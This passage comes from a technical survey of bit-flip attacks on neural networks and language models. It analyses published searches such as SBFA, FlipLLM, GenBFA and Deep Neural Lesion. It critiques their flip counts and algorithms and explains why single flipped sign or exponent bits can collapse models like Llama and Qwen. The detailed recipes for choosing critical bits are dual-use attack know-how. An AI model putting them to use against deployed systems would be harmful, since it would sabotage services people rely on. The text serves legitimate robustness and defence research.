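The algorithm takes 0.1% of one layer rather than of the whole model, but this doesn't give 8,000 either. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the attention matrices have 4.2 or 16.8 million weights, so 0.1% is about 4,200 or 16,800. A normalisation layer has 4,096 weights and would give only four candidates, fewer than the five flips found.

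The 8,000 figure is probably correct and the percentage wrong, because the paper repeats 8,000 in its timing experiment. If so, the search considers one weight in a million, and it could return only one in 10^30 of all five-bit sets of most significant bits.

It is also unclear what "layer" means. Khalil and Hoque say that the damaging bits lie mostly in attention matrices and normalisation layers, and rarely in the feed-forward parts, where GenBFA probably found its three flips. A search of a single matrix could not pick bits from both an attention matrix and a normalisation layer in one run, but a search of a whole transformer block could. If the normalisation weights were floating-point numbers, as they often are in quantised models, their most significant bit would be the sign bit, and flipping it does not produce the largest possible change.

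### The running-time projections

Khalil and Hoque report that running time grows in proportion to the number of candidates. For a model with 27 billion weights, that gives:

18 hours × 27,000 / 8,000 ≈ 61 hours

*FlipLLM* projects 2,700 to 3,400 GPU hours, about 50 times as many, and calls this a conservative estimate based on linear scaling. The numbers may come from *RIFT*, which reports about 930 CPU hours for 8,000 candidates. Scaling that linearly from 8 billion weights to 27 billion gives about 3,140 hours. The same calculation gives about 8,140 hours for 70 billion weights and 13,950 for 120 billion, close to the low end of the FlipLLM projections of 8,000–10,000 and 14,000–17,000. The table may therefore mix measurements in GPU hours with projections in CPU hours. The projections make FlipLLM look much slower on large models than its own measurements imply, but they don't affect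 the flip counts.

The paper's other errors are small. It gives the five flips as 6.23 × 10⁻⁸ % of LLaMA's bits, but that is their share of its roughly 8.03 billion weights. Their share of the bits is an eighth of that, about 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ %. The listed times give an average speed-up over GenBFA of 2.2, not the 1.9 in the text. The 570 questions used during the search are about 4% of the MMLU test, not a tenth.

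### Code and later versions

The flip counts don't depend on the printed algorithm being right. Anyone who has the five bit positions can flip them and run MMLU. If accuracy collapses, the minimum is at most five flips, however the search found those bits. But the faults in the reward and step count affect the claim that Q-learning explains the result, and they prevent others from rebuilding the search from the paper.

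Khalil and Hoque planned to release their code once the paper was accepted, and IEEE HOST's *HOST 2026 Program* (2026) lists their talk for 7 May 2026. The code would show which reward the implementation used and how many actions a generation contains. Das and colleagues have made the GenBFA code public.

The published version of the companion paper, *RIFT* (Khalil, Khaliq and Hoque, 2026), which appeared at the electronic design conference DATE, doesn't resolve these points. It keeps the minus sign, and its algorithm saves a new set only if that set's reward is lower than the best so far, which starts at minus infinity. No reward can be lower than that, so the search as printed would always return the empty set. Starting at plus infinity would fix this and would be consistent with treating the reward as a quantity to minimize, but one harmless flip would still score better than the set of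 five flips that makes the network fail.

### Smaller sets in the repeated runs

The counts in the FlipLLM table are averages, but an upper bound should come from the smallest failing set. *RIFT* reports how much the counts vary over 15 runs, which shows that some runs found smaller failing sets than the average.

For GPT-2 Large, Khalil and colleagues report an average of 5.1 flips with a standard deviation of 0.6. Flip counts are whole numbers, so the counts from the 15 runs must add up to 76 or 77. If none was below five, the standard deviation would be at most about 0.5, from 14 fives and one seven. At least one run must therefore have ended with four flips or fewer. The average final accuracy was 0.34%, so no run can have ended much above 15 × 0.34%, or about 5%, which means the smaller set also broke the model.

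DeepSeek-V2 averaged 5.8 flips, so at least one run needed five or fewer. LLaMA 3.1 8B averaged 5.3 in the main experiment, which doesn't show whether any run needed fewer than five. In a later experiment, it averaged 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If that experiment also had 15 runs, the counts total 75 but vary, so at least one run needed four or fewer.

These bounds may still be well above the minimum. A search that starts from an empty set tests a single flip at the beginning of each episode, so 50 episodes may test only a few dozen of the 8,000 candidates individually. Testing them all individually would take 8,000 tests, about as many as removing flips one at a time from the full starting set until five remain.

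## Language models that fail from one flipped bit: SBFA and single-bit scans

If flipping one bit makes a model fail, that bit is a minimum flip set, because the only smaller set is empty and the undamaged model works. A single test of the model with that bit flipped is enough to prove this, however the bit was found.

A minimum of one flip holds only for a given model, threshold, test and set of addressable bits. Removing addressable bits can raise the minimum if the critical bit is among them, but adding more can't change it. The minimum can also depend on the test. Guo and colleagues found a flip that lowers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 0% on MMLU under exact-match marking, so the minimum for that test is one. A flip found the same way left the model at 32% on ARC-Easy, which is above chance, so it doesn't show that one flip is enough there.

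SBFA (Sneaky Bit-Flip Attack), published in September 2025, ranks weights by a proxy score, tests the top 100 on the model and selects the flip that lowers accuracy most. If accuracy is still above chance, it leaves that flip in place and starts another round.

### A score limited to ordinary values

The proxy score of a weight is:

score = |slope of the loss| × largest |change| that one allowed flip can make

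SBFA allows a flip only if the new value lies between the smallest and largest weights in the same layer. Guo and colleagues add this rule because flips in floating-point exponents can produce infinities that crash the program, and because an extremely large weight is easy to detect. The rule also makes the results more informative, because floating-point networks often fail when one weight jumps to 10³⁸, while SBFA's flips keep the weight within its layer's existing range.

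Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, and one of them is 0.5, stored as a 16-bit floating-point number with five exponent bits. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 32,768, which the rule excludes. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, a change of 1, and flipping the lowest exponent bit gives 1, a change of 0.5. The sign flip makes the largest allowed change, so if the slope is 0.2, the score is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

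The score doesn't depend on the direction of the slope. If the slope here is positive, the loss rises when the weight rises, so the sign flip should reduce the loss and the flip to 1 should increase it. The published algorithm keeps only the highest-scoring bit of each weight, so it would test the sign flip and never the flip to 1. The 2019 search by Rakin and colleagues avoids this mistake by ruling out flips in the wrong direction.

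### How SKIP search prunes the list

SBFA finds the 100 highest scores with a procedure called SKIP search. In each layer, it sorts the weights from steepest slope to flattest and works down the list. It keeps the 100 best candidates found so far across all layers.

An allowed flip can change a weight by at most the layer's range, which is the layer's largest weight minus its smallest. A weight's score is therefore at most its slope times that range. Once this limit falls below the 100th-best score, SKIP search stops checking weights in that layer.

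Suppose the range is 2 and the 100th-best score is 0.3. A weight with a slope of 0.2 could score up to 0.4, so SKIP search calculates its score. The next weight has a slope of 0.14 and could score at most 0.28, so it can't enter the list. The remaining weights in the layer can't either, because their slopes are no steeper. The 100th-best score can only rise, so none of the skipped weights could qualify later.

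Apart from ties, SKIP search therefore returns exactly the same 100 candidates as scoring every weight. (The printed pseudocode stops only if the list holds more than 100 entries, which never happens because it trims the list after each insertion. The text gives the right condition.)

On Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14.8 billion weights, SKIP search calculated only 15,569 scores, a 950,000-fold reduction. It probably reduces running time by a much smaller factor, because the program still has to compute and sort all the slopes. Scoring every weight would take about 2.4 × 10¹¹ simple calculations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds, although Guo and colleagues call this infeasible. Their timed run took about 18 minutes, including 138 seconds to rank the candidates and 788 seconds to test them.

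SBFA's pruning always keeps the flip with the highest score, but it can discard the flip that does the most damage. Suppose a hidden neuron outputs max(0, w − 50), where the weight w is 0 and the layer's integer weights go up to 100. A small change in w doesn't affect the output, so the slope and score for w are zero. Yet flipping b₆ raises w to 64 and the neuron's output to 14, which could change every answer. SBFA would never test this flip, so a critical bit may still exist even if SBFA doesn't find one.

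### Critical bits in seven models

Guo and colleagues tested seven language models on MMLU and SST-2, giving 14 cases for each way of storing and attacking the weights. In bfloat16, one flip was enough to make the model fail in all 14. They also quantised the models to 8 bits with a library that leaves small tensors, such as biases and normalisation weights, in floating point. One flip was again enough in all 14 cases when the search could flip bits in both integer and floating-point tensors (the mixed setting), and in 11 when it could flip bits only in the integer tensors.

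The table shows how many bits brought accuracy below chance when flipped alone, with MMLU before the slash and SST-2 after it.

| Model | bfloat16 | 8-bit integers only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 / 8 | 2 / 1 | 8 / 5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 / 62 | 2 / 31 | 62 / 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 / 15 | 2 / none | 3 / 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 / 30 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 / 37 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 6 |
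| Gemma3-12B | 22 / 7 | none / none | 22 / 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52 / 59 | 2 / 9 | 4 / 13 |

In the three cases where the search found no single critical bit, it made three flips on Qwen3-4B and five and seven on Gemma3-12B. These counts are upper bounds because the search is greedy, and a single critical bit may lie outside the candidates it tested. The seven-flip result is weak evidence of failure, because the model scored 43% on SST-2, where chance is 50%. On 100 test sentences, a model whose true accuracy is 50% would score 43% or less about one time in ten. SBFA makes such a low score more likely by reporting the lowest score among many candidates and the best of three runs.

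Nearly all the single flips in the results left accuracy at 15% or less, most at exactly 0%, so sampling error can't explain those failures, though it does affect the smaller differences. The undamaged 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B appears twice, with MMLU accuracies of 63% and 73%. The two settings differ only in which bits the search may flip, so the gap probably comes from the choice of 100 questions.

The counts of critical bits are a poor measure of how vulnerable each model is. Each search tests about 100 candidates at a time, so a count of 62 is mainly evidence that the score ranked candidates well, and thousands of other critical bits could exist. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of the critical bits were in one early feed-forward matrix. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix, the search still found 18 critical bits elsewhere, mostly in the corresponding matrix of a neighbouring layer. The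 exclusion made room in the top 100 for candidates that the original search may never have tested.

The counts of critical bits also vary within the papers. The comparison with earlier methods lists 39 critical bits on MMLU for a Llama model in the mixed setting, but the main results list 4. The comparison's caption refers to Llama 3.1 but the row refers to Llama 3, so either the models differ or the count changes greatly between runs. For Qwen-1.8B, the table gives 74 critical bits and the text gives 71.

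### Comparison with sets of three and five flips

Das and colleagues needed three flips to bring the 8-bit LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to 0% on MMLU, and Khalil and Hoque needed five to bring the 8-bit LLaMA 3.1 8B to 0.21%. SBFA's single flip suggests that neither set is a minimum, but it doesn't prove this, because the experiments differ in several ways:

- Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have different weights, and the label on SBFA's comparison leaves the version in doubt.
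- Guo and colleagues copied the three-flip result from the earlier paper instead of running GenBFA on their own copy of the model. A different quantisation scheme would give the same bit a different effect.
- The comparison uses the mixed setting, which includes floating-point tensors that Das and colleagues excluded. SBFA did also find single critical bits among the integers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
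- GenBFA and FlipLLM flip only the most significant bit of each weight, while SBFA considers every bit position.
- Guo and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 questions.

The comparison marks GenBFA as "failed" in the column for single critical bits. This means only that GenBFA didn't report any, because it searched for a set of flips. Making SBFA's flip in the exact model files the other teams used, then running MMLU once on each, would show whether that flip breaks them too.

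A comparison on the same model is more conclusive. On Qwen-1.8B, the 2019 greedy search and SBFA had the same range rule, addressable flips and test. The greedy search needed 13 flips and SBFA needed one, so the greedy search returned a set 13 times the minimum size. On the 8-bit Llama model, the greedy search without the range rule needed three flips on MMLU, while SBFA needed one.

The gap may come from how the two searches choose candidates. SBFA can test dozens of bits in one sensitive layer, while the 2019 method tests only one, and SBFA evaluates them by accuracy instead of loss.

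### Scans of single flips

Hong and colleagues studied single flips in image classifiers six years before SBFA. They flipped every bit, one at a time, in eight small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the largest with 85,670 weights, or 2.7 million bits. Unlike a search of 100 candidates, these scans count every critical bit. A complete scan of VGG16 would have taken about 942 days on their computers, so for five large ImageNet networks they flipped only the top exponent bit in samples of 20,000 weights. All 19 networks they studied had at least one weight where a single flip destroyed more than 90% of the original accuracy.

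In five of the networks, they found that every damaging flip among the sign and exponent bits changed a 0 to a 1. Positive weights were more dangerous than negative ones, because ReLU turns large negative sums into 0. When they replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, the share of weights with a critical bit rose from 50% to 99%.

Scanning every bit of a large language model is infeasible, but random flips can also reveal critical bits without a proxy score. Liu and Chen flipped roughly 200,000 bits in each random trial on the 8-bit OPT-125M. To find the cause of a failure, they narrowed down the set of flips step by step and then tested the remaining flips individually. If one flip is responsible and each step halves the set, this takes about 18 steps.

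They report one verified critical flip in each of three models. All three are sign-bit flips:

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 |

With a failure threshold of 100, the minimum is one for each of these models.

The failure rate also gives a rough estimate of how many critical bits a model has. Liu and Chen flipped each bit with probability 0.0003. If n bits can each cause failure alone, a trial misses all of them with probability (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ. In OPT-125M, 5.2% of trials failed, which gives n ≈ 178. In Qwen2.5-7B, 3.4% of 1,000 trials failed, which gives about 115. These estimates are too high if some failures needed several flips together.

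In Llama-2-7B, only one of Liu and Chen's 1,000 trials failed, which suggests about three critical bits. Yet Wang and colleagues found 64 single flips in the same model that each raised perplexity above 100, and with that many critical bits about 19 of the 1,000 trials should have failed. The quantisation schemes probably explain the difference. Wang and colleagues use one scale for a whole matrix, so a sign-bit flip changes any weight by about the size of the largest weight in the matrix. Liu and Chen use a separate scale for each output channel, so the change depends on the largest weight in that channel.

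### The same flips in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Developers usually build one by connecting an image-processing network to an existing language model and training further, which may change the language model's weights but not its layout. Wang and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether critical bits found in a language model stay critical in the vision-language models built on it.

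The researchers started with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They used five selection methods, taking 64 bits from each method for each model, and tested every flip separately, restoring the weights each time. They then flipped the bits at the same positions in nine vision-language models, three for each language model, without any new search. They tested these models on 300 questions about images, each requiring a short written answer.

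The table shows how many of the 64 flips removed at least half of the model's accuracy, for two of the selection methods. It gives the results for the three vision-language models as a range.

| Language model and selection method | In the language model | In its vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Das and colleagues | 1 | 64 |
| Llama-2-7B, Rakin and colleagues | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B, Das and colleagues | 62 | 62–63 |
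| Mistral-7B, Rakin and colleagues | 44 | 33–46 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Das and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Rakin and colleagues | 3 | 5–6 |

For each of the nine vision-language models, at least one single-bit flip cut accuracy by half or more, so the minimum number of flips at that threshold is one. Establishing this did not require searching the models' weights.

A model that guesses on the multiple-choice test keeps more than half of Llama-2-7B's original accuracy, whereas a model that writes nonsense scores close to zero on questions that need a written answer. The jump from 1 to 64 for Llama-2-7B therefore doesn't show that adding vision made the model more fragile. Perplexity is a fairer comparison, and it rose above 1,000 for 61 single-bit flips in the language model and 63 in each vision-language model.

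Hong and colleagues had seen the same kind of transfer in image classifiers. They copied the first ten layers of a large network into a new classifier for traffic signs or flowers, left those layers unchanged and trained the rest. All the weights they had found vulnerable in the copied layers were still vulnerable in the new classifier, and so were more than half of those in the retrained layers.

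### Why one weight can matter so much

The damage from a changed weight depends on the signal that the weight multiplies:

change in output = input signal × change in weight

In OPT-125M, the critical flips that Liu and Chen traced were all in weights that multiply the same input channel. That channel's signal reached about 6, while most neighbouring signals were between −0.2 and 0.2, so a flip there disturbed the output about 30 times as much as the same flip on a typical neighbouring channel. In Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the critical weight multiplied the strongest of several thousand input channels in its layer.

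Some weights also produce a very large signal that the rest of the model depends on. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call these super weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, and found between one and six in each model they list. When they set one super weight in Llama-7B to zero, average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, close to guessing, and perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they instead set 7,000 other very large weights to zero, accuracy fell by less than a point.

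In the models Yu and colleagues examined, super weights are in the last matrix of a feed-forward block, usually in an early layer. One of that matrix's inputs is unusually large, and the super weight multiplies it into a huge output. The model adds each block's output to a running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, so the huge value stays in the same position through most of the network. When they removed the super weight of Llama-7B, this value shrank by 75%.

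Such values are called massive activations. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a model typically has fewer than ten, and they act as constants that hardly depend on the input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that tokens carrying a massive activation give later attention layers almost identical inputs whatever the text, and that many attention heads direct much of their attention to these tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds this concentrated attention in the layers after the massive activation first appears. Removing one weight can therefore disturb attention in most of the model.

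This explanation is incomplete. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation by hand, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. The super weight also affects the other tokens, and without it the model gives far too much probability to common words and punctuation such as "the" and commas.

A single bit flip can reduce a super weight to almost zero. Flipping the sign bit of a large positive integer can do this, as can changing an exponent bit from 1 to 0 in floating point. Hong and colleagues found that no flip from 1 to 0 did serious damage in image classifiers, but because of super weights, this may not hold for language models.

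A flip can also produce a value far larger than later layers normally receive. Many language models divide the running list by its root mean square between layers. Suppose the list holds 4,096 numbers of size 1, and a flip turns one of them into 1,000. The root mean square rises from 1 to about 15.7, so the division shrinks all the other numbers to about 0.06, and the next layer receives very little of the information they carried.

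This may be why Guo and colleagues found so many critical bits in one early feed-forward matrix of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Super weights are too few to account for dozens of critical bits, but each input to that matrix is multiplied by 4,096 weights. If one input is very large, a flip in any of those weights could create a new massive activation. Guo and colleagues didn't measure the signals at their critical bits, so this explanation is untested.

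A weight's size is not a reliable guide to its importance. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the super weights listed by Yu and colleagues to zero in five models, and perplexity rose to more than 3,500 in each. They had no such list for five other models, so they removed two of the largest weights instead, which had almost no effect. They conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models, but Yu and colleagues' method, which looks for spikes in the signals, might have found super weights in these five models too. One of the five is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which SBFA found single critical bits in every format tested.

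Subramanian and colleagues also ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, a small language model, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time. If critical bits depend on signals this stable, a search needs only a few examples to find them, and a flip found on one test should usually hurt the model's performance on others.

Gemma models seem harder to break with one flip. Wang and colleagues found few damaging flips in Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that weaker activation outliers may partly explain this, but they haven't tested it. SBFA found no single critical bit in the integer weights of Gemma3-12B.

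## Choosing bits without data or gradients: Deep Neural Lesion

The approximate searches described so far all run the model, either to compute gradients or to test candidate flips. Deep Neural Lesion (DNL) picks bits by reading the stored weights and never runs the model. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv describe the method in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, which they posted in February 2025 and published in a journal in March 2026.

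### The rule and the reasons for it

DNL flips the sign bits of the weights with the largest absolute values in a network's first ten layers. In a convolutional network, it flips at most one sign bit per kernel, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image.

The preference for large weights comes from pruning, the practice of deleting the weights that a network needs least. A change Δ in one weight raises the loss by about

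gΔ + ½hΔ²

where g is the slope and h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Training ends where the slopes are close to zero, which leaves the second term. In floating point, a sign flip turns a weight θ into −θ, so Δ is −2θ and the estimated rise is 2hθ². Among weights with similar curvature, the largest therefore do the most damage. This estimate is rough, because it holds only for small changes and reversing one of the largest weights is a big one. It also doesn't carry over to 8-bit integers, where flipping b₇ moves all weights equally.

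The evidence for targeting early layers is mainly experimental. ShuffleNetV2, a compact image classifier, has its largest weights in late layers. Five flips chosen by weight size from the whole network lowered its accuracy by only 0.4% of the starting value, while a single flip chosen from the first ten layers lowered it by 93.9%. Galil and colleagues suggest that an early error passes through every later layer, and they cite an upper limit on how much those layers can amplify it. An upper limit doesn't rule out that the later layers could shrink the error.

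The rule of one flip per kernel prevents flips from cancelling out. Suppose a kernel detects edges with the weights 1 and −1 on neighbouring pixels. If both pixels are 0.8, the kernel outputs 0. Flipping the sign of the first weight changes the output to −1.6, but flipping both signs returns it to 0. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips lowered accuracy by 81%. Adding a third flip in the same kernel as an earlier one reduced the drop to 47%, while adding it in a different kernel increased the drop to 94%.

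A variant called 1P-DNL makes one forward and one backward pass on a random input, such as an image of pure noise. It adds up the network's outputs, computes the slope g of that sum for each weight, and ranks the weights by

|θ| + |θg + ½θ²g²|

with g² standing in for the curvature. The second part of this score actually estimates the effect of doubling the weight. For a sign flip, the same approximation gives −2θg + 2θ²g². If θg is −2, the second part of the score is 0, while the estimate for a sign flip is 12. The two agree only in being large when θg is large.

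### Results on 48 image classifiers

Galil and colleagues tested both variants on 48 ImageNet classifiers with up to ten flips. The table shows the relative accuracy drop for some of these classifiers after one flip and after ten.

| Network | Size only: 1 flip, 10 flips | With one pass: 1 flip, 10 flips |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 97.2%, 99.8% | 17.2%, 99.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 22.4%, 99.9% | 99.8%, 99.9% |
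| ResNet-50 | 6.7%, 51.9% | 99.4%, 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | 13.0%, 88.9% | 13.0%, 88.9% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 3.5%, 90.7% | 1.5%, 12.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.7%, 28.4% | 3.3%, 60.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 2.1%, 32.4% | 2.1%, 32.4% |

Ten flips chosen by size lowered accuracy by more than 60% in 42 of the 48 networks. At most ten of the 48 fell below 0.2% accuracy within ten flips, which is the stricter standard for failure that Rakin and colleagues use.

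With the extra pass, the first flip alone took the accuracy of MobileNet-V2, MobileNetV3-Small and MNASNet-0.5 below 0.2%, so the minimum for each is one flip. The abstract reports that two sign flips lower ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8%, but this result also needs the extra pass. Two flips chosen by weight size alone lower ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.6%.

The extra pass increased the average damage over one to ten flips in 21 networks, left it unchanged in 15 and reduced it in 12. Some of these comparisons are inexact because the network's starting accuracy differs between the two sets of results, which suggests different trained weights.

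Random sign flips are far less harmful. After 100,000 of them, 32 of the 48 networks still had more than half of their original accuracy.

Flipping only sign bits can also miss smaller sets of flips that make the network fail. Ten flips of the top exponent bit did more damage than ten sign flips in five of 11 classifiers and less in the other six. For ResNet-18, the average drop over one to ten exponent flips was 99.8%. Since no drop can exceed 100%, the first flip alone must have caused a drop of at least 98%.

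The paper's comparison with earlier searches is hard to use because its numbers conflict with the results for individual networks. The comparison lists a 99.7% drop for ResNet-50 after eight flips chosen by size, but the detailed results give 40.8%. For Inception-V3 after two flips, the comparison lists 99.8% and the detailed results give 2.0%. The comparison is also described as covering 8-bit models, but an appendix gives the same numbers for full-precision models.

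### Two flips in a mixture-of-experts model

Galil and colleagues also used 50 mathematics problems to test three language models trained to reason step by step. The table gives the number of flips and the resulting relative drop in accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before | Layers searched | Size only | With one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | first five blocks | 2 flips: 100% | 1 flip: 71.8%; 4 flips: 100% |
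| Qwen3-4B | 86% | first five blocks | 30 flips: 2.3% | 28 flips: 95.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | all | 14 flips: 100% | 4 flips: 95.3% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | first five blocks | 32 flips: 100% | 17 flips: 100% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. Each token passes through only a few of them. Two sign flips in two different experts lowered the model's score from 78% to 0% and made it repeat one sentence over and over. With 27 random sign flips in the same blocks instead, the model still scored 70%.

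This collapse is surprising because most tokens never pass through either expert. Galil and colleagues suggest that a few tokens pick up the error and attention then spreads it to later ones. In one case they inspected, an exponent flip had damaged an expert that handled only 4.14% of the tokens. The model used that expert while reading the question but not for the first several tokens of its answer, yet the answer was gibberish from the first word.

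Both sign flips were in the last matrix of an expert in an early layer. Yu and colleagues found super weights in similar places. Subramanian and colleagues report that such matrices hold 80% of a model's ten largest weights, so a rule that selects weights by size will often choose from them.

The upper bound of two flips is for attacks that flip only sign bits. When the rule flipped the top exponent bit instead, one flip brought each of the three models to 0%, so their minimum is one if the attacker can flip exponent bits. A single random exponent flip left Qwen3-30B-A3B at 6%.

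The results also depend on which layers the bits are chosen from, and the rule doesn't specify this. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, choosing from all layers instead of the first five blocks raised the number of flips from two to seven. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, 30 flips in the first five blocks had almost no effect. Someone has to run the damaged model to find out which range of layers works.

### Where the rule fails

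ResNet-152, EfficientNet-B7 and EfficientNetV2-L each lost less than 40% of their accuracy after ten flips with either variant. ResNet-152 still classified about 53% of the images correctly. The paper includes these results in its appendix, with a remark that some models degrade more gradually, but its discussion of limitations covers only attackers who can't reach all the weights.

These three networks may not be robust, because the rule can miss very damaging bits. Ten flips chosen by size cut EfficientNet-B5's accuracy by only 22%, but six flips chosen with the extra pass cut it by 98.5%. Galil and colleagues don't report a gradient search on the three resistant networks, so we don't know whether a small set of flips would make them fail.

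The rule probably also misses the best bits in Nemotron Nano 8B. NVIDIA built that model from Llama 3.1 8B, and Guo and colleagues found single critical bits in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their search could flip exponent bits as well as sign bits, which may explain part of the gap between one flip and 17. But a weight's magnitude also seems to be a poor guide to its importance in this model family, since removing the two largest weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had almost no effect.

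Some sets that DNL finds probably contain unnecessary flips. In EfficientNet-B4, nine flips chosen by size lowered accuracy by 9.4% and ten lowered it by 97.8%. The tenth flip alone may be enough, which a single test could confirm or rule out.

With the extra pass, the same network lost 99.9% of its accuracy after seven flips but only 9.2% after eight. If the eight flips include the seven, the eighth undid almost all the damage. If not, the program may have drawn a new random input for each flip count. The choice of input would then matter far more than it appeared to in the paper's separate test, where the drop had a standard deviation of about two points over ten random inputs.

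### Language models without gradients

Almalky and colleagues first posted *Invisible Hands* in November 2025, under the title *Ghosting Your LLM*. Their search replaces the gradient with two indices. The first compares the standard deviation of the signals entering and leaving each layer, and the search picks the layer where it changes most. The second ranks the weights in that layer by

|weight| × strength of the signal that it multiplies

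where the strength is the Euclidean size of that signal over a sample of text. In floating point, a sign flip changes the neuron's output by twice this product, so the index directly measures the immediate effect. Like DNL's rule, the index fits 8-bit integers less well.

The search needs no gradients, but it does need data and tests. It runs a model on public text to compute both indices, then flips the most significant bit of each top candidate in turn and measures perplexity on the text, stopping when it reaches 100. The searcher also needs a public model with the same architecture as the target. Almalky and colleagues expect the chosen positions to work in fine-tuned copies but report no test on a model with different weights. Wang and colleagues carried flips over from language models to vision-language models, which suggests that the chosen positions would often work in such copies.

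Choosing bits without gradients seems to require few extra flips. One flip was enough to make each of four models with 16-bit weights fail. With 4-bit weights, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B needed one flip and Llama-2-13B needed three. The 8-bit Qwen3-8B needed six. Llama-2-13B only just failed after three flips, with a perplexity of 105. It still scored 40.5% on HellaSwag, so it would not have failed if the threshold had been 25% on that test, the score expected from guessing.

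The main saving is in memory, which Almalky and colleagues say falls by a factor of eight to ten. For Llama-3-8B, the 16-bit weights alone take up 16 GB of the 68 GB they estimate, so a reduction that large would also require storing the weights at lower precision. They also say that one search works for any number of tasks, whereas GenBFA needs a new search for each. But the flips that GenBFA found using astronomy questions also ruined the model on every other subject.

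### Quantised networks with unknown weights

Abumandour and colleagues assume the attacker knows even less. Their method needs only the architecture, including each tensor's shape and number format. It flips random bits in the small high-precision tensors that quantised networks keep, without reading weights, computing gradients or running the model.

The bits can be chosen without knowing the weights because the convolutional networks tested store each bias as a 32-bit integer with a scale s. Flipping bit k raises or lowers the bias by s × 2ᵏ, whatever its original value, and the changed bias affects every input.

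Six of these networks, five that classify images and one that recognises spoken commands, dropped to the accuracy of always guessing the most common class within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs. Four language models dropped to chance within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run needed 14 flips in the classifier that was hardest to break and 24 in the language model that was hardest to break. When the random flips could land on any parameter bit, 64 flips broke the language models in at most 12.5% of runs.

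On four of the classifiers, this random method needed a median of 2 to 4 flips, while the 2019 gradient search needed 6 to 19. It needed fewer because it draws from tensors that the gradient search didn't use, not because it is better at choosing bits.

The language models need more random flips because they store these tensors in floating point, where most bits belong to the fraction and flipping them does little harm. Suppose one bit in 32 is critical, such as the top exponent bit of each 32-bit number. Random flips would then break the model within 64 tries in 87% of runs, close to the lowest rate that Abumandour and colleagues measured. If that explanation is right, these tensors contain many critical bits, and the minimum number of flips needed to break these models is one.

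### Easy instances of a hard problem

No fast algorithm can find the minimum flip set of every network unless P = NP, but choosing which weights to flip by their size makes many trained networks fail within ten flips. This is probably because these networks have many small failing sets, so even a crude rule can find one.

If an attack succeeds with more than one flip, that doesn't show that it used the fewest possible. Two sign flips bring Qwen3-30B-A3B's score to zero, but one might be enough. Ruling that out by testing all 30 billion sign bits at one second each would take about 950 years on one machine.

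The size-only rule also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, we can multiply all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by 8 and divide its outgoing weights by 8 without changing the network's outputs. Each sign flip still does exactly as much damage as before, so the minimum set of sign flips is unchanged, but the order of the weights by size changes. By enlarging the incoming weights of unimportant neurons this way, we could fill the top of the list with harmless flips.

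This rescaling also undermines Galil and colleagues' guarantee of a minimum amount of damage, which they derive by assuming that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, so a trained ReLU network's loss is always flat in some direction, and the guaranteed damage is then zero.

This rule therefore works well on trained networks partly because training tends to leave influential weights large. Other searches may still work on a network rescaled to defeat it. Rescaling leaves the product θg unchanged, because the slope shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows, so a search that ranks weights by that product alone would rank them in the same order as before.

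## How the searches compare, and what their counts show about defences

The failing sets reported for the seven methods contain one to 13 flips, but these counts can't be used to rank the methods or the models because each method has its own addressable bits, failure threshold and evaluation set. The table gives one typical result for each method.

| Search and model | Addressable bits | Failure threshold | Evaluation set | Pruned before the search | Search rule | Smallest set reported | Cost | Lower bound |
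|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFAVerifier, small digit classifiers | all bits, one weight or bias at a time | class changes on one image | 20 images, one by one | parameters already proved safe | exact integer program | 1 | about 200 seconds per image on one network | 2 flips for 51 of 120 cases |
| Progressive Bit Search, 8-bit ResNet-18 | all 93.5 million weight bits | accuracy below 0.2% | 50,000 images; loss on 128 or 256 | all but one bit per layer, each round | greedy | 13 (median of five) | 312 forward passes | none |
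| Integer program with ADMM, 8-bit ResNet-18 | 8,192 bits in the last layer | one image moves to a chosen class | that image and 512 to protect | nothing further | relax to continuous values, then round | 7.4 on average | 223 seconds per image | none |
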